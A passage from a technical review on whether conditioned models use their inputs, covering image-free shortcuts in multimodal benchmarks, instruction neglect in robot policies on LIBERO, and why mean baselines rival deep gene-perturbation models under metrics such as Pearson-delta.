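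Other benchmarks built by filtering have the same limitation. For *KMMMU*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2026) started with 68,214 Korean exam questions and removed every question that any of four models could answer, this time when given the images, which left 3,466. They then selected 627 questions that three other models got wrong, and they describe this subset as a test relative to those models rather than a neutral measure of difficulty.

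Filtering can also go out of date. Lee and colleagues note that MMMU-Pro already excluded questions that at least three of four text-only models could solve. GPT-5.1 still answered 48% of the remaining questions correctly without images, nearly twice the chance score.

Keeping all the questions and counting how many each model answers correctly only with the image, and how many only without it, would be more informative. The first number minus the second is the net benefit of the image. B-Clean hides the second number completely, because it removes every question that a candidate answers correctly without the image.

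### Benchmarks that need the image

A low score without the image is much easier to interpret when the same model scores well with it. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 522 image and video tasks that people find easy, such as judging whether a car would fit between two parked ones. The models answer in their own words rather than choosing from a list. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. People scored 93.1%.

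GPT-6 Astra uses the visual input, at least on these tasks. Without it, the model solved only 4 of the 522 tasks on all three attempts. Its successes without the input were mostly on questions with two possible answers, where it gave one of the two and made up details to support it.

Kołos and colleagues wrote their Polish questions with the same goal, rewriting or discarding those that models could answer without the image. They also tried giving models the image and the options without the question. GPT-5.4 still scored 47.7% on multiple choice, compared with 62.5% when it had the question. The correct option often fit the image so much better than the others that the model could identify it. A test that removes only the image would miss this shortcut, which uses the image but not the question.

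Singla and colleagues studied how the wording of a question affects the need for an image. They took 540 images from 21 public benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each. Six fairly small open models answered 40–69% of the original questions correctly with the images, but only 5–9% without them. These results are far from those in *Mirage*, although the two studies used different models, questions and marking.

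All eleven models that Singla and colleagues tested did worst on the questions that Gemini had written from the image alone. Phi-4 Multimodal, for example, fell from 49.8% on the original questions to 10.0%. The new questions are probably just harder. Human reviewers corrected 43% of the reference answers in this set, compared with 12–22% in the other three. Singla and colleagues see the new questions as resisting textual shortcuts, but the text alone was worth less than 10% on the original questions, so losing it can't explain most of a 40-point drop.

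### Degraded and altered images

A model can need the picture and still use little of its detail. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a certain object is in a picture. The models scored 94–98% with the full picture and 50–57% without it, so they clearly used it. But they still scored 76–81% when the researchers blacked out three quarters of the picture.

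Lan and colleagues consider this fall disproportionately small, but it isn't obvious how large it should be. Suppose half the correct answers are "yes", and a careful viewer says "yes" only when they recognise the object. They get every "no" question right, so their accuracy is 50% plus half the percentage of objects they can still recognise. To score 78%, they need to recognise 56% of the objects, which seems possible if many are large or have a distinctive part left uncovered.

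In another experiment, Lan and colleagues deleted three quarters of the image tokens, the pieces into which a model divides a picture. Accuracy fell by only about 3% for the two models with a steady decline. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an earlier part of the model had already mixed information between the pieces. The researchers acknowledge this, so they also altered the pictures themselves.

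In a more revealing test, they used an image generator to replace the object in question with something unrelated. Before the swap, the six models tested had answered "yes" for 93–99% of the pictures that contained the object. After it, the correct answer was "no", but the models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. LLaVA-1.5-7B, the oldest of the six, had the highest rate, and Qwen3-VL-4B had the lowest. Unless many of the edits left the object visible, the models were often inferring its presence from the rest of the scene.

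## Do robot policies use the instructions they are given?

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually build one by further training a vision-language model to imitate recordings of a robot arm doing tasks. The trained model, which roboticists call a policy, receives the latest images and the instruction and returns a short series of movements. Each movement is a few numbers that specify how to move and turn the hand and how to set the gripper. The robot carries out some of these movements, takes new images and runs the model again.

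The most common test is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks from 2023. Each of its four suites has ten tasks, with 50 starting states per task. A program checks whether the robot reaches the goal within a time limit.

| Suite | How the tasks differ | What identifies the task |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | The goal is always the same, but the objects start in different places | The scene or the instruction |
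| Object | The robot puts a different item in a basket, and each item comes with its own set of other objects | The scene or the instruction |
| Goal | One scene supports ten different goals | Only the instruction |
| Long | The tasks have several steps | The scene or the instruction |

### Blank and meaningless instructions

In October 2025, two research groups reported serious weaknesses in models that score well on LIBERO. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered the tasks in seven ways, such as moving the camera, changing the lighting or rewording the instruction. Rewording lowered the success rates of ten models by an average of 25 percentage points, the second-smallest drop of the seven.

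Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT, one of the best models, a blank instruction, and its success on the Object suite barely changed. On the same suite, they also changed which object the instruction named, for example asking for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup when both were in the scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually went for the original item. They concluded that models "tend to ignore language instructions completely".

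*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaced an instruction to put the salad dressing in the basket with strings such as "fdsgfdsgsd". The robot made nearly the same movements as before. The paper shows this for only one task, also from the Object suite, so the result adds little to the blank-instruction test.

When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing, the robot still reached for the spot where it usually stood. This can happen because LIBERO's test scenes are almost identical to its training scenes. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) found that in six of the ten Object tasks, the target is in exactly the same place in all 50 starting states. They moved the targets by 4 to 12 cm, keeping only positions where a separate model usually succeeded. Two models that both scored about 98% on the standard states then scored 22.1% and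 89.5%. A model can therefore score well on the Object suite even if it ignores the target's position or the instruction.

### Suites that need the instruction

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, tested OpenVLA-OFT and another model, π0.5, on three of the suites. They kept the starting state fixed and gave the robot the instruction for another task that was possible in the same scene. They then checked the goal conditions of all the tasks to see which task the robot had completed. They also degraded the instructions in steps, down to gibberish and a blank instruction.

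| Suite | Model | Completes the new task after a swap | Completes the intended task with gibberish or a blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 10–13% |
| | π0.5 | 97% | 7–12% |
| Object | OpenVLA-OFT | 0–1% | 97–100% |
| | π0.5 | 28% | 62–72% |
| Spatial | OpenVLA-OFT | – | 61–64% |
| | π0.5 | – | 76–79% |

(The Spatial tasks share one goal, so the goal conditions can't show which instruction the robot followed.)

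OpenVLA-OFT almost always follows a swapped instruction in the Goal suite and almost never in the Object suite. A single version trained on all four suites followed the new instruction 98% of the time in Goal and 0% in Object, so the difference isn't due to training a separate version for each suite. The conclusion that models ignore language completely describes OpenVLA-OFT's behaviour on Object well, but it is too broad.

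When OpenVLA-OFT receives gibberish instructions in the Goal suite, it does one default task, such as turning on the stove, regardless of the intended task. The suite has ten tasks, so the default matches the intended one about a tenth of the time.

Fei and colleagues reported that blank instructions caused a significant fall in success only on the Long suite. Xie and Alanwar, citing the same study, say that the model also lost most of its success on the Goal suite. Their own results support this. Ide and colleagues also found that none of eight models exceeded 10% success on Goal with a blank instruction.

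The Object results for π0.5 are harder to classify. After a swap, it completed the new task in 28% of attempts, the original task in 30% and neither in 42%. It clearly responds to the instruction, but often fails at both tasks when the scene and the instruction disagree. Two models can therefore differ greatly in how the same redundant instruction affects them.

The policy discussed earlier, which Lian and colleagues trained without any instructions, succeeded in 90.2% of Spatial trials, so the scene was enough for it. The drop in the Spatial suite with unreadable instructions therefore doesn't mean that the robot needed instructions. It probably reflects some reliance on the instruction, confusion caused by strange text, or both.

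In an experiment by Xie and Alanwar, adding a visual clue that made the instructions redundant was not enough to make a policy neglect them. They painted a coloured square in the corner of every training image in the Goal suite, with a different colour for each task. The policy still followed a conflicting instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, it completed the task indicated by the square in only 7–8% of attempts.

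They argue that the model didn't need to learn what the squares meant because it could already use instructions before this training. That is plausible, but they didn't test it directly, and the reason may instead be that a small square is harder to learn from than a whole scene. Either way, redundancy allows a policy to neglect the instruction but doesn't force it to.

### Following instructions but failing on new wording

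Ide and colleagues ran a similar swap test on eight models in the Goal suite, with 500 attempts per model for each kind of instruction. They also added two neutral words, such as "instead presumably", to the correct instruction. SmolVLA-LP is SmolVLA with further training on LIBERO-Plus data.

| Model | Correct instruction | With two extra words | Another task's instruction: named task | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
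| π0 | 81.2% | 78.6% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 87.4% | 87.8% | 86.4% | 4.8% |
| SmolVLA | 77.6% | 16.0% | 82.8% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA-LP | 87.2% | 36.0% | 86.0% | 0.0% |
| VLA-JEPA | 96.8% | 97.2% | 97.4% | 4.6% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.6% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 5.8% |
| EVO-1 | 89.0% | 84.4% | 89.6% | 3.6% |
| X-VLA | 97.6% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 9.2% |

When given another task's instruction, each of the eight models completed that other task about as often as it completed a task with the matching instruction. None ever completed the original task. This is very strong evidence that all eight use the instruction in this suite. However, adding two words to the instruction cut SmolVLA's success rate by 61.6 points and SmolVLA-LP's by 51.2.

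On the Object suite, Ide and colleagues also added pairs of words drawn at random from a list of 200 that includes "giraffe" and "volcano". This test addresses the possible objection that "instead" isn't neutral. SmolVLA lost 36.3 points and SmolVLA-LP lost 69.1, while the other six models changed by at most 4.5. So SmolVLA and SmolVLA-LP respond strongly to the text even where the scene already identifies the task.

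SmolVLA may use each instruction as a label for a task and fail to match the label when the wording changes. A swap test can't rule this out, because the swapped instructions are sentences from the training data. Testing whether a policy understands its instructions also requires rewording them, in a suite whose tasks can't be completed without them.

Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026) reworded the instructions in the Goal suite in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*. With light rewording, π0 succeeded in 91.4% of attempts and π0.5 in 95.0%. When the instructions described familiar objects indirectly, such as calling a wine bottle a sealed container for "grape-based drinks", π0's success rate fell to 7.4% and π0.5's to 30.4%. Those descriptions are awkward even for people, but the gap shows that coping with synonyms is a weak test of understanding.

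Sensitivity to wording can also distort tests of other abilities. LIBERO-Plus adds technical settings, such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381", to the instructions in 84.7% of its test cases, so a test meant to change only the camera angle also changes the text. When Ide and colleagues removed the settings, SmolVLA-LP's success rate on the Object suite of LIBERO-Plus rose from 7.3% to 59.0%, overtaking π0, which rose from 43.9% to 46.7%. Apart from the two SmolVLA models, no model changed by more than 8.2 points on any suite.

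### Is success without an instruction good or bad?

Fei and colleagues treat success with a blank instruction as a sign that a policy neglects its instructions, but Zhan and colleagues see it as robustness. Across LIBERO, π0 succeeded in 25.2% of attempts with blank instructions, and π0.5 in 50.1%. Zhan and colleagues then changed how the policies choose their movements, amplifying the instruction's effect on their output. This raised the success rates to 63.4% and 70.5%, which they count as an improvement.

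Lian and colleagues' policy, which had never received an instruction, averaged 71.4% over the same four suites. The modified policy's score of 70.5% with blank instructions is therefore about what one would expect from a policy that can't use language at all. This score doesn't show that the modified policy neglects language, since the policy may use an instruction when it has one, but it isn't evidence of better language understanding either. In a real kitchen, a robot that receives no instruction should arguably do nothing.

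Results with shuffled word order are also ambiguous. π0 still scored 89.4% and π0.5 scored 95.2%, which could mean that they rely on a few key words or mostly on the scene. The Goal suite helps distinguish these explanations because its scene doesn't identify the task. There, Xie and Alanwar found that OpenVLA-OFT still completed the requested task 74% of the time when given only the instruction's content words, so key words seem to carry much of the information.

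### Measuring redundancy in the data

Before testing any policy's behaviour, one can also check whether the instruction can be predicted from the images. This means measuring H(C | X), introduced earlier as the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene.

Lian and colleagues measured how much probability a trained robot model assigns to the true instruction when it is given only the image. On the Goal suite, the average negative log probability per token (a word or piece of a word) was 8.51 for an ordinary model and 9.47 for LangForce, their method for making policies rely more on language. Higher values mean the model assigns the true instruction a lower probability. They interpret LangForce's higher value as healthier uncertainty about the task, and the ordinary model's lower value as overconfidence from guessing the instruction from the scene.

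The numbers don't support this interpretation well. If ten instructions are equally likely, the uncertainty about the whole sentence is ln 10, or about 2.3. The ordinary model's value of 8.51 for each token is equivalent to choosing among about 5,000 equally likely tokens every time, so it was evidently bad at predicting even the standard phrasing that the instructions share. A model that could no longer produce English would get an even higher value, which this measure would treat as better.

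A classifier trained for this purpose would work better. It would choose among a suite's ten instructions from the first image of each attempt, since in later images the arm is already moving towards its target, which would make the task too easy. On average, the classifier's loss on new images can't be lower than H(C | X), so a loss near zero would show that the instruction is redundant. A high loss would be weaker evidence that the instruction is needed, since a better classifier might still predict it from the image.

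Training a policy without instructions tests redundancy more directly, but the average success rate can hide differences between tasks. On RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated kitchen tasks, Lian and colleagues' policy without instructions succeeded in 44.7% of attempts, compared with 47.8% for the ordinary policy. It did slightly better than the ordinary policy on tasks that involved putting something in a cabinet, drawer or microwave and closing it (54.0% against 50.3%), but much worse on tasks that involved moving an object from a plate to somewhere else (42.0% against 58.5%). The instructions therefore seem to matter for some of these tasks.

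### What a benchmark needs

A policy that ignores the instruction can do no better than to pick the most common task for each scene. If it can complete only one task per attempt, its success rate is at most

the average over scenes of max P(instruction | scene),

where the maximum is over the possible instructions. This limit is 10% for the Goal suite and 100% for a suite in which every scene has one task. Averaging the four LIBERO suites gives a limit of about 77.5%, so even a perfect average score would leave most of the benchmark untested for neglect. A benchmark that is meant to detect neglect needs scenes with several possible tasks, and it should report those scenes separately.

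The test also has to record which task, if any, the robot completes. A robot that fails at the requested task may have done the original task instead, or it may have done neither, as happened in many of π0.5's Object attempts.

The requested task should be one that the robot can do in that scene, because otherwise a policy could fail for lack of skill. In the Object suite, the training data never included a request for the tomato sauce in the alphabet soup's scene, so some failures after a swap could come from the unfamiliar combination. That doesn't explain most of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, in which it carried out the original task. The Goal suite avoids this problem because the robot has practised all ten tasks in the same scene.

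Tests of new wording also need these scenes. X-VLA scored 99.2% on the Object suite with 32 extra words in the instruction, but it could have done that without using the instruction at all. Its 98.2% on the Goal suite with eight extra words is much better evidence that it can find the request in a cluttered sentence.

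## Why did predicting the average beat models of gene perturbation?

Biologists can switch off a gene in a cell, or make it more active, and then measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. In a Perturb-seq experiment, they use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to perturb different genes in different cells and leave some cells unperturbed as controls. Testing every gene in every type of cell would be very expensive, so researchers train models on some perturbations to predict the effects of others. The conditioning input is the perturbed gene, and the output is a profile, a list with one activity value for each measured gene. Evaluators usually average the predicted profiles for a perturbation and compare the result with the average profile of real cells with that perturbation.

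Several of the best-known models are large neural networks. GEARS uses a database of gene functions to relate new genes to familiar ones, and scGPT first learned general patterns of gene activity from millions of cells. In 2025, several research groups reported that these models did no better than a mean baseline, which averages gene activity across all the perturbed cells in the training data and predicts that same average for every new perturbation.

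### The 2025 benchmarks

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested models on genes that were not perturbed in the training data. It measured the distance between predicted and true profiles over the 1,000 most active genes. On three datasets, no deep model did consistently better than predicting the average or using a simple linear model.

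They found more direct evidence that the models were insensitive to their input when the task was to predict the effect of perturbing two genes at once. For most measured genes, the predictions of scGPT and two other pretrained models did not vary across perturbations. The predictions of GEARS and scFoundation, another pretrained model, varied considerably less than the real data. This evidence doesn't depend on the choice of metric. All the models also had larger errors than an additive baseline, which adds up the known effects of perturbing each gene alone.

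Earlier comparisons had missed the problem partly because their baselines were weak. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, the paper that introduced GEARS, compared its single-gene predictions with a baseline that assumed no change from the controls, a method that spreads effects through a gene network, and an older model called CPA. It did not compare them with the average of the perturbed cells, and Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues point out that CPA was not designed to predict the effects of unseen perturbations.

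The data contained predictable differences between perturbations, despite the success of the mean. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also built a linear model that described each gene by the effects of perturbing it in a separate experiment, and this model consistently beat all the others, including the mean. Its task was easier, though, because it had some information about every test perturbation.

### Pearson-delta and the shared shift

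As with Enformer's correlations across genes, the plain correlation between a predicted and a true profile mostly reflects each gene's typical activity. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) found correlations above 0.95 on most of its datasets, with little difference between models.

Researchers therefore subtract the average profile of the control cells first:

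Pearson-delta = correlation(predicted − control, true − control)

They compute this correlation across genes for each perturbation, then average over perturbations. The subtraction removes each gene's normal activity but leaves any change that all the perturbations share.

Suppose an experiment measures four genes, and every perturbation causes a shared shift of (4, 2, −2, −4) in their activity. Perturbation A also adds (1, −1, −1, 1), and perturbation B adds the opposite. The total changes from control are (5, 1, −3, −3) for A and (3, 3, −1, −5) for B. Their average is the shared shift, so the mean baseline predicts (4, 2, −2, −4) for both.

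For A, the products of predicted and true changes add up to 20 + 2 + 6 + 12 = 40. The squared predictions add up to 40 and the squared true changes to 44. The predicted and true changes both average zero, so the correlation is 40/√(40 × 44) = 0.95. The mean baseline also scores 0.95 on B, although it makes the same prediction for both perturbations.

We can also measure the changes from the average of the perturbed cells. The true change for A is then (1, −1, −1, 1), and the mean baseline predicts (0, 0, 0, 0). Its squared errors add up to 4, which equals the total variation, so its R-squared is 0. The table compares four predictions for perturbation A.

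| Prediction for A | Pearson-delta | R-squared from the perturbed mean |
|---|---|---|
| The true change | 1 | 1 |
| The shared shift | 0.95 | 0 |
| The true change for B | 0.82 | −3 |
| No change from control | undefined | −10 |

Predicting the effect of the wrong perturbation still gives a Pearson-delta of 0.82. As the bottom row also shows, a no-change baseline is easy to beat because a model only has to learn the shared shift.

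Real data behave much like this example. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) found in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that the mean baseline's Pearson-delta averaged 0.07 higher than that of GEARS and 0.10 higher than that of scGPT. On the 20 genes that each perturbation changed most, the differences were not statistically significant.

Wong and colleagues noticed that cells with a given perturbation looked much like all the other perturbed cells, except in the activity of the perturbed gene. They improved the baseline by setting that gene's predicted activity to zero when CRISPR switches it off, or to twice its average when CRISPR activates it. This version responds to the conditioning input, but it contains no information about how one gene affects another. For this reason, some evaluators now leave the perturbed gene out of the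 score.

### Where the shared shift comes from

*Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) studied the shared shift in ten datasets. On all ten, the mean baseline had a higher Pearson-delta for unseen single genes than CPA, GEARS and scGPT. The paper measured the shared shift by the cosine similarity between each perturbation's change and the average change, which is 1 when the two changes point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. The similarity averaged 0.76 in a dataset on genes involved in one cellular process and 0.32 in a genome-wide screen.

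Across the ten datasets, this similarity correlated at 0.91 with scGPT's Pearson-delta and at 0.95 with that of GEARS. We would expect such strong correlations if the models mostly predicted the shared shift. A perfect model would score 1 on every dataset, however large the shared shift, so its scores would not vary with the similarity. Ten datasets from six sources are a small sample, but correlations this high are unlikely to be due to chance.

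The choice of genes can cause a shared shift, since genes with related functions tend to have related effects. Cells can also react to many perturbations in the same way. In one RPE1 dataset, 46% of perturbed cells were in the G1 phase of the cell cycle, compared with 25% of controls. Viñas Torné and colleagues attribute the difference to chromosome damage, which makes these cells stop dividing. When they removed perturbed cells until the proportions in each phase roughly matched the controls, the models' scores fell significantly.

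A shared shift is therefore often real biology, and a model should predict it. But the shift doesn't help researchers choose which gene to target, because it is the same for every gene.

When Viñas Torné and colleagues measured changes from the average perturbed profile instead of from the controls, every method scored low on unseen single genes, though scGPT did slightly better than the rest. scGPT could also partly identify which unseen perturbations cause severe chromosome damage, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.73, where guessing gives 0.5. No other method was much better than guessing. So scGPT makes some use of the perturbed gene, even though the mean baseline beats it on Pearson-delta.

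### Noisy controls

In *Diversity by Design*, Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,000 datasets to find out what makes the mean baseline score well. The datasets varied in eight respects, such as the number of genes, the strength of the perturbations and the size of the shared difference between perturbed and control cells. The mean baseline's Pearson-delta tended to be higher when this difference was larger, with a correlation of 0.54. When they varied the difference artificially in two real datasets, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.58.

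The number of control cells mattered about as much. The baseline tended to score higher when there were fewer controls, with a correlation of −0.48 in the simulations and −0.64 and −0.74 in the real datasets. A likely reason is that Pearson-delta subtracts the same control profile from both the prediction and the truth. If that profile comes from only a few cells, its random errors end up in both differences and make them correlate.

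The mean baseline can score well on Pearson-delta even without a shared shift. Suppose the average profile of the perturbed cells matches the controls' true average profile, but the errors in the measured control profile vary as much across genes as the specific effects of a perturbation. The mean baseline's expected Pearson-delta is then about √(1/2), or 0.71. Measuring more control cells reduces the problem, but Mejia and colleagues found diminishing returns. They recommend using the perturbed cells, which are usually much more numerous, as the reference.

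Mislabelled controls are another risk. Wong and colleagues found that a popular copy of one dataset labels many perturbed cells as controls. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used that copy, but their main error measure uses the controls only to choose which genes to score.

### Is squared error a good alternative?

Viñas Torné and colleagues and Mejia and colleagues agree about Pearson-delta, but they disagree about plain squared error. Viñas Torné and colleagues regard it as more robust to the shared shift, because the reference cancels out:

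(predicted − reference) − (true − reference) = predicted − true

They also found that squared-error scores did not rise or fall with the size of the shared shift across datasets. Mejia and colleagues object that squared error treats all genes equally, though most perturbations meaningfully change only a few. A model can therefore miss all the important changes and still have a low average error.

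These claims are compatible because they concern different faults. Squared error doesn't reward the shared shift the way Pearson-delta does, but in *Systema* the mean baseline still matched the deep models on squared error. A metric can therefore be robust to the shared shift and still fail to detect a model that ignores the perturbation.

A positive control shows the second fault most clearly. Mejia and colleagues split the cells with each perturbation into two halves and used one half's average to predict the other's. This prediction, which they call a technical duplicate, contains the perturbation's real effects, so a sensible metric should rank it above the mean baseline. On one of their datasets, it came last on unweighted squared error, behind the mean baseline and even the control average.

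A calculation with invented effects shows how this can happen. Suppose a perturbation changes five of 8,192 genes by 10 units each. Each half's average has noise with a variance of 1 per gene, while the mean baseline comes from so many cells that its noise is negligible.

| Prediction | Expected squared error, all genes | Expected squared error, the five changed genes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean baseline | 8,692 | 505 |
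| Technical duplicate | 16,384 | 10 |

The duplicate's error is 2 for every gene because both halves are noisy. The mean baseline's error is only 1 for each unchanged gene, and there are so many of these that its overall error is lower, even though it misses every effect.

*Bias-variance analysis* (2025), a supplement to another benchmark of such models, analyzes a simple linear model. As in the earlier shrinkage example, predicting no effect can beat fitting the correct kind of model. This happens exactly when the square of the true effect is smaller than the variance of its estimate. The supplement adds that scoring only the genes that respond strongly can reverse the result.

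Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, note that a selection of only those genes "lacks all negative examples", so the score doesn't penalise a model for falsely predicting that hundreds of other genes will change. For training models, they suggest squared error on highly active genes, which avoids some of the noisiest measurements but may still leave out genes that matter.

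### Weighted metrics

Mejia and colleagues keep all the genes but give more weight to those that set a perturbation apart. For each gene, they calculate a t-statistic, which compares its activity under one perturbation with its activity under all the others. They take the absolute value, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, square it, and then divide by the total so that the weights w add up to 1. The weighted squared error is

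Σ wᵢ (trueᵢ − predictedᵢ)².

They also define a weighted R-squared. Let dᵢ be the true difference between gene i's activity and its average over all perturbed cells, let pᵢ be the predicted difference, and let m = Σ wᵢdᵢ be the weighted average of the true differences. Then

weighted R² = 1 − Σ wᵢ(dᵢ − pᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ(dᵢ − m)².

The mean baseline cannot score above 0. It predicts no difference from the average, so every pᵢ is 0 and the numerator is Σ wᵢdᵢ². Because the weights add up to 1, the denominator is Σ wᵢdᵢ² − m². The denominator is never larger than the numerator, so the fraction is at least 1 and the score is at most 0.

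In the four-gene example with equal weights, m is 0 and the mean baseline scores exactly 0. With weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, m is 0.6 and the baseline scores 1 − 1/0.64 = −0.56. A model that scores −0.3 would then beat the mean baseline, so one should always report the baseline's score too.

The proof covers only one constant prediction, and another may do better. Suppose each of ten perturbations raises a different gene by 10 units, and the metric puts all its weight on that gene. The mean baseline predicts a rise of 1 for every gene, so its weighted squared error is 81. Predicting a rise of 10 for every gene gives an error of 0. Mejia and colleagues similarly warn that a model trained only on changed genes would learn to predict high activity in every perturbation for a gene that rose in just one. Giving the other genes some weight increases the error of this strategy but doesn't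 rule it out.

Mejia and colleagues then trained GEARS with the weighted error. On unseen pairs of genes, this raised the median weighted R-squared from −0.068 with ordinary squared error to 0.555, close to the technical duplicate's score. An unweighted correlation over the changed genes also improved, so GEARS had not just adapted to the weights. Its predictions also recovered much of the real variation between perturbations. This suggests that ordinary squared error had caused much of the collapse during training, as well as hiding it during evaluation.

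The 0.555 is less impressive than it looks, because GEARS had seen every gene in these pairs perturbed on its own. A model could do well by adding the two single-gene effects, and Mejia and colleagues did not include an additive baseline in this comparison. *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells*, a review of the field, calls that baseline the decisive control for combinations. The weighted error helped less on unseen single genes, where adding is impossible. There, GEARS overtook the mean baseline when Mejia and colleagues counted only the 5% of perturbations that changed the most genes.

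*Needles in the Haystack* reports that weighted training also improved several other families of models on metrics not used in training.

### Do deep models beat the mean after all?

*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (Miller et al., 2025) argues that the negative results came largely from the metrics. Miller and colleagues tested 13 metrics on 14 datasets by checking how well each one separated positive controls from uninformative predictions. Squared error and Pearson-delta often did poorly, while weighted metrics and rank-based metrics did consistently well. The perturbation discrimination score, which a public competition called the Virtual Cell Challenge adopted in a modified form, is rank-based. On the metrics that passed this test, deep models beat the mean, control and linear baselines, and sometimes the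 additive baseline too.

Choosing metrics this way is reasonable, because the check uses no deep model and so can't simply favour the metrics on which deep models win. But the study is not independent of *Diversity by Design*. According to Drug Discovery News' *Shift Bioscience demonstrates improved metric calibration enhances virtual cell model performance*, the work comes from Shift Bioscience, which also employs the earlier paper's first authors.

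The metrics can't fully explain the result either. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues inspected the predictions directly and found them nearly constant for most genes, and Mejia and colleagues had to retrain GEARS to restore variation in its predictions. Both sides' results can still be right. A model whose predictions vary too little, but in the right direction and on the right genes, would beat the mean on a sensitive metric but be hard to distinguish from it on a metric averaged over thousands of genes.

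Palla, in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*, accepts that the new reference profile separates good models from collapsed ones but objects that the profile depends on the dataset and on how researchers split it. If they average all the perturbations, the test data leak into the metric. If they average only the training perturbations, the reference changes with each split, so scores from different splits are not really comparable. An external reference would avoid both problems, but Palla doesn't know what it should be.

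The four-gene example shows how much the reference can matter. Suppose only perturbation A is in the training data, so the reference is A's profile instead of the average of A and B. The true change for B is then (−2, 2, 2, −2), with a total variation of 16. A model that predicts the shared shift for B now has an R-squared of 1 − 4/16 = 0.75, up from 0, although its prediction is the same. With hundreds of training perturbations, the average would move much less, but some datasets have fewer than a hundred.

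Palla also points out that users want to simulate an experiment, and a real experiment compares treated cells with untreated ones. A model could predict the difference between two perturbations well and still be wrong about what either does to a healthy cell. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze similarly object that scores measured from the perturbed mean are harder to interpret and that it is unclear what a good baseline for them would be. Reporting squared error alongside a perturbation-specific score would partly address these problems. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* considers the dispute unsettled and advises choosing metrics for the intended use.

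### Newer comparisons

An average over many perturbations may hide the cases where a model is useful. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* introduces Baseline Saturation, which essentially applies the skill formula to a simple baseline. It measures how much of the range between the negative and positive controls the baseline covers for a given perturbation. Across nine datasets, baselines nearly solved about 40% of the evaluations and failed on about 30%. On those 30%, scGPT, GEARS and a third deep model beat the baselines. The deep models recovered which genes respond and in which direction, but not by how much.

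This is encouraging, but the comparison somewhat favours the deep models. If two equally good predictors make different mistakes, picking the cases where one fails will make the other look better. A fair comparison would weigh the gain on these cases against any loss on the rest. The failures do make biological sense, though, since they occur mostly for perturbations whose effects are unlike the dataset's average.

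Li and colleagues compared 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 metrics. When they scored whole profiles, perturbations with small effects were the easiest to predict, because predicting almost no change is nearly correct. When they scored changes from the controls, perturbations with large effects were easier. They also found that pretrained models lost variety during further training on perturbation data, and that scGPT's predictions moved closer to the population average the longer this training lasted.

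PerturbNet, which generates a whole population of cells for each perturbation, was the best method at finding which genes change. On unseen single genes, its predicted list of changed genes had an average overlap of 0.56 with the real list, while most other methods failed on several datasets. Part of this lead may come from the statistical test researchers use to make such lists. The test depends on the spread between cells as well as the average change, so a model with realistic averages but too little spread can produce a bad list.

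*A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme version of this problem. Many models predict one profile per perturbation, and evaluation software copies it many times to match the number of real cells. The copies have no spread, so even tiny changes register as significant in the test. With 100 copies and 100 control cells, copying multiplies the test statistic by about 7.62 without adding any information. Of 621 million perturbation-gene combinations, 67.1% passed the significance threshold.

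After limiting the effect of this artefact, Panagopoulos and colleagues compared eight methods, including GEARS and two constant baselines, on six datasets. A random forest with features from a database of gene functions did best overall. So a fairly simple model can use the identity of the perturbed gene to beat the mean, and a large neural network should be able to do at least that.

How well a constant prediction scores also depends on how researchers select the data. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen (2026) predicted categories, such as whether a gene's activity goes up or down. Predicting each gene's most common category, whatever the perturbation, was 62–80% accurate on curated benchmarks but did badly on the full, unfiltered data.

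For predictions in a new type of cell, the strongest simple baseline ignores the cell line instead of the perturbed gene. *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) compares eleven methods that train on three cell lines and predict responses in a fourth. Averaging the effects of the same perturbation in the training lines gave the highest Pearson-delta, because many effects are similar in all four lines. *SCALE* (2026) reports a model that predicted the size of responses better than two mean baselines, especially for strong responses, and that passed tests of whether it was just copying the average response.

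*A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) offers an explanation of why models built on pretrained networks so often predict something close to the average. In the models it examines, the decoder represents each perturbation as one direction in a low-dimensional space, and the training perturbations largely determine that space. Replacing one perturbation's direction with another's makes the model predict the second perturbation's response, so the models do use the conditioning input. However, their predictions are reliable only when the true response resembles one from the training data. Users can't know the true response before running the experiment, but they can measure how far a prediction lies from the nearest training response, which gives some warning that the prediction may be unreliable.

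## Can a metric be built that a constant output cannot pass?

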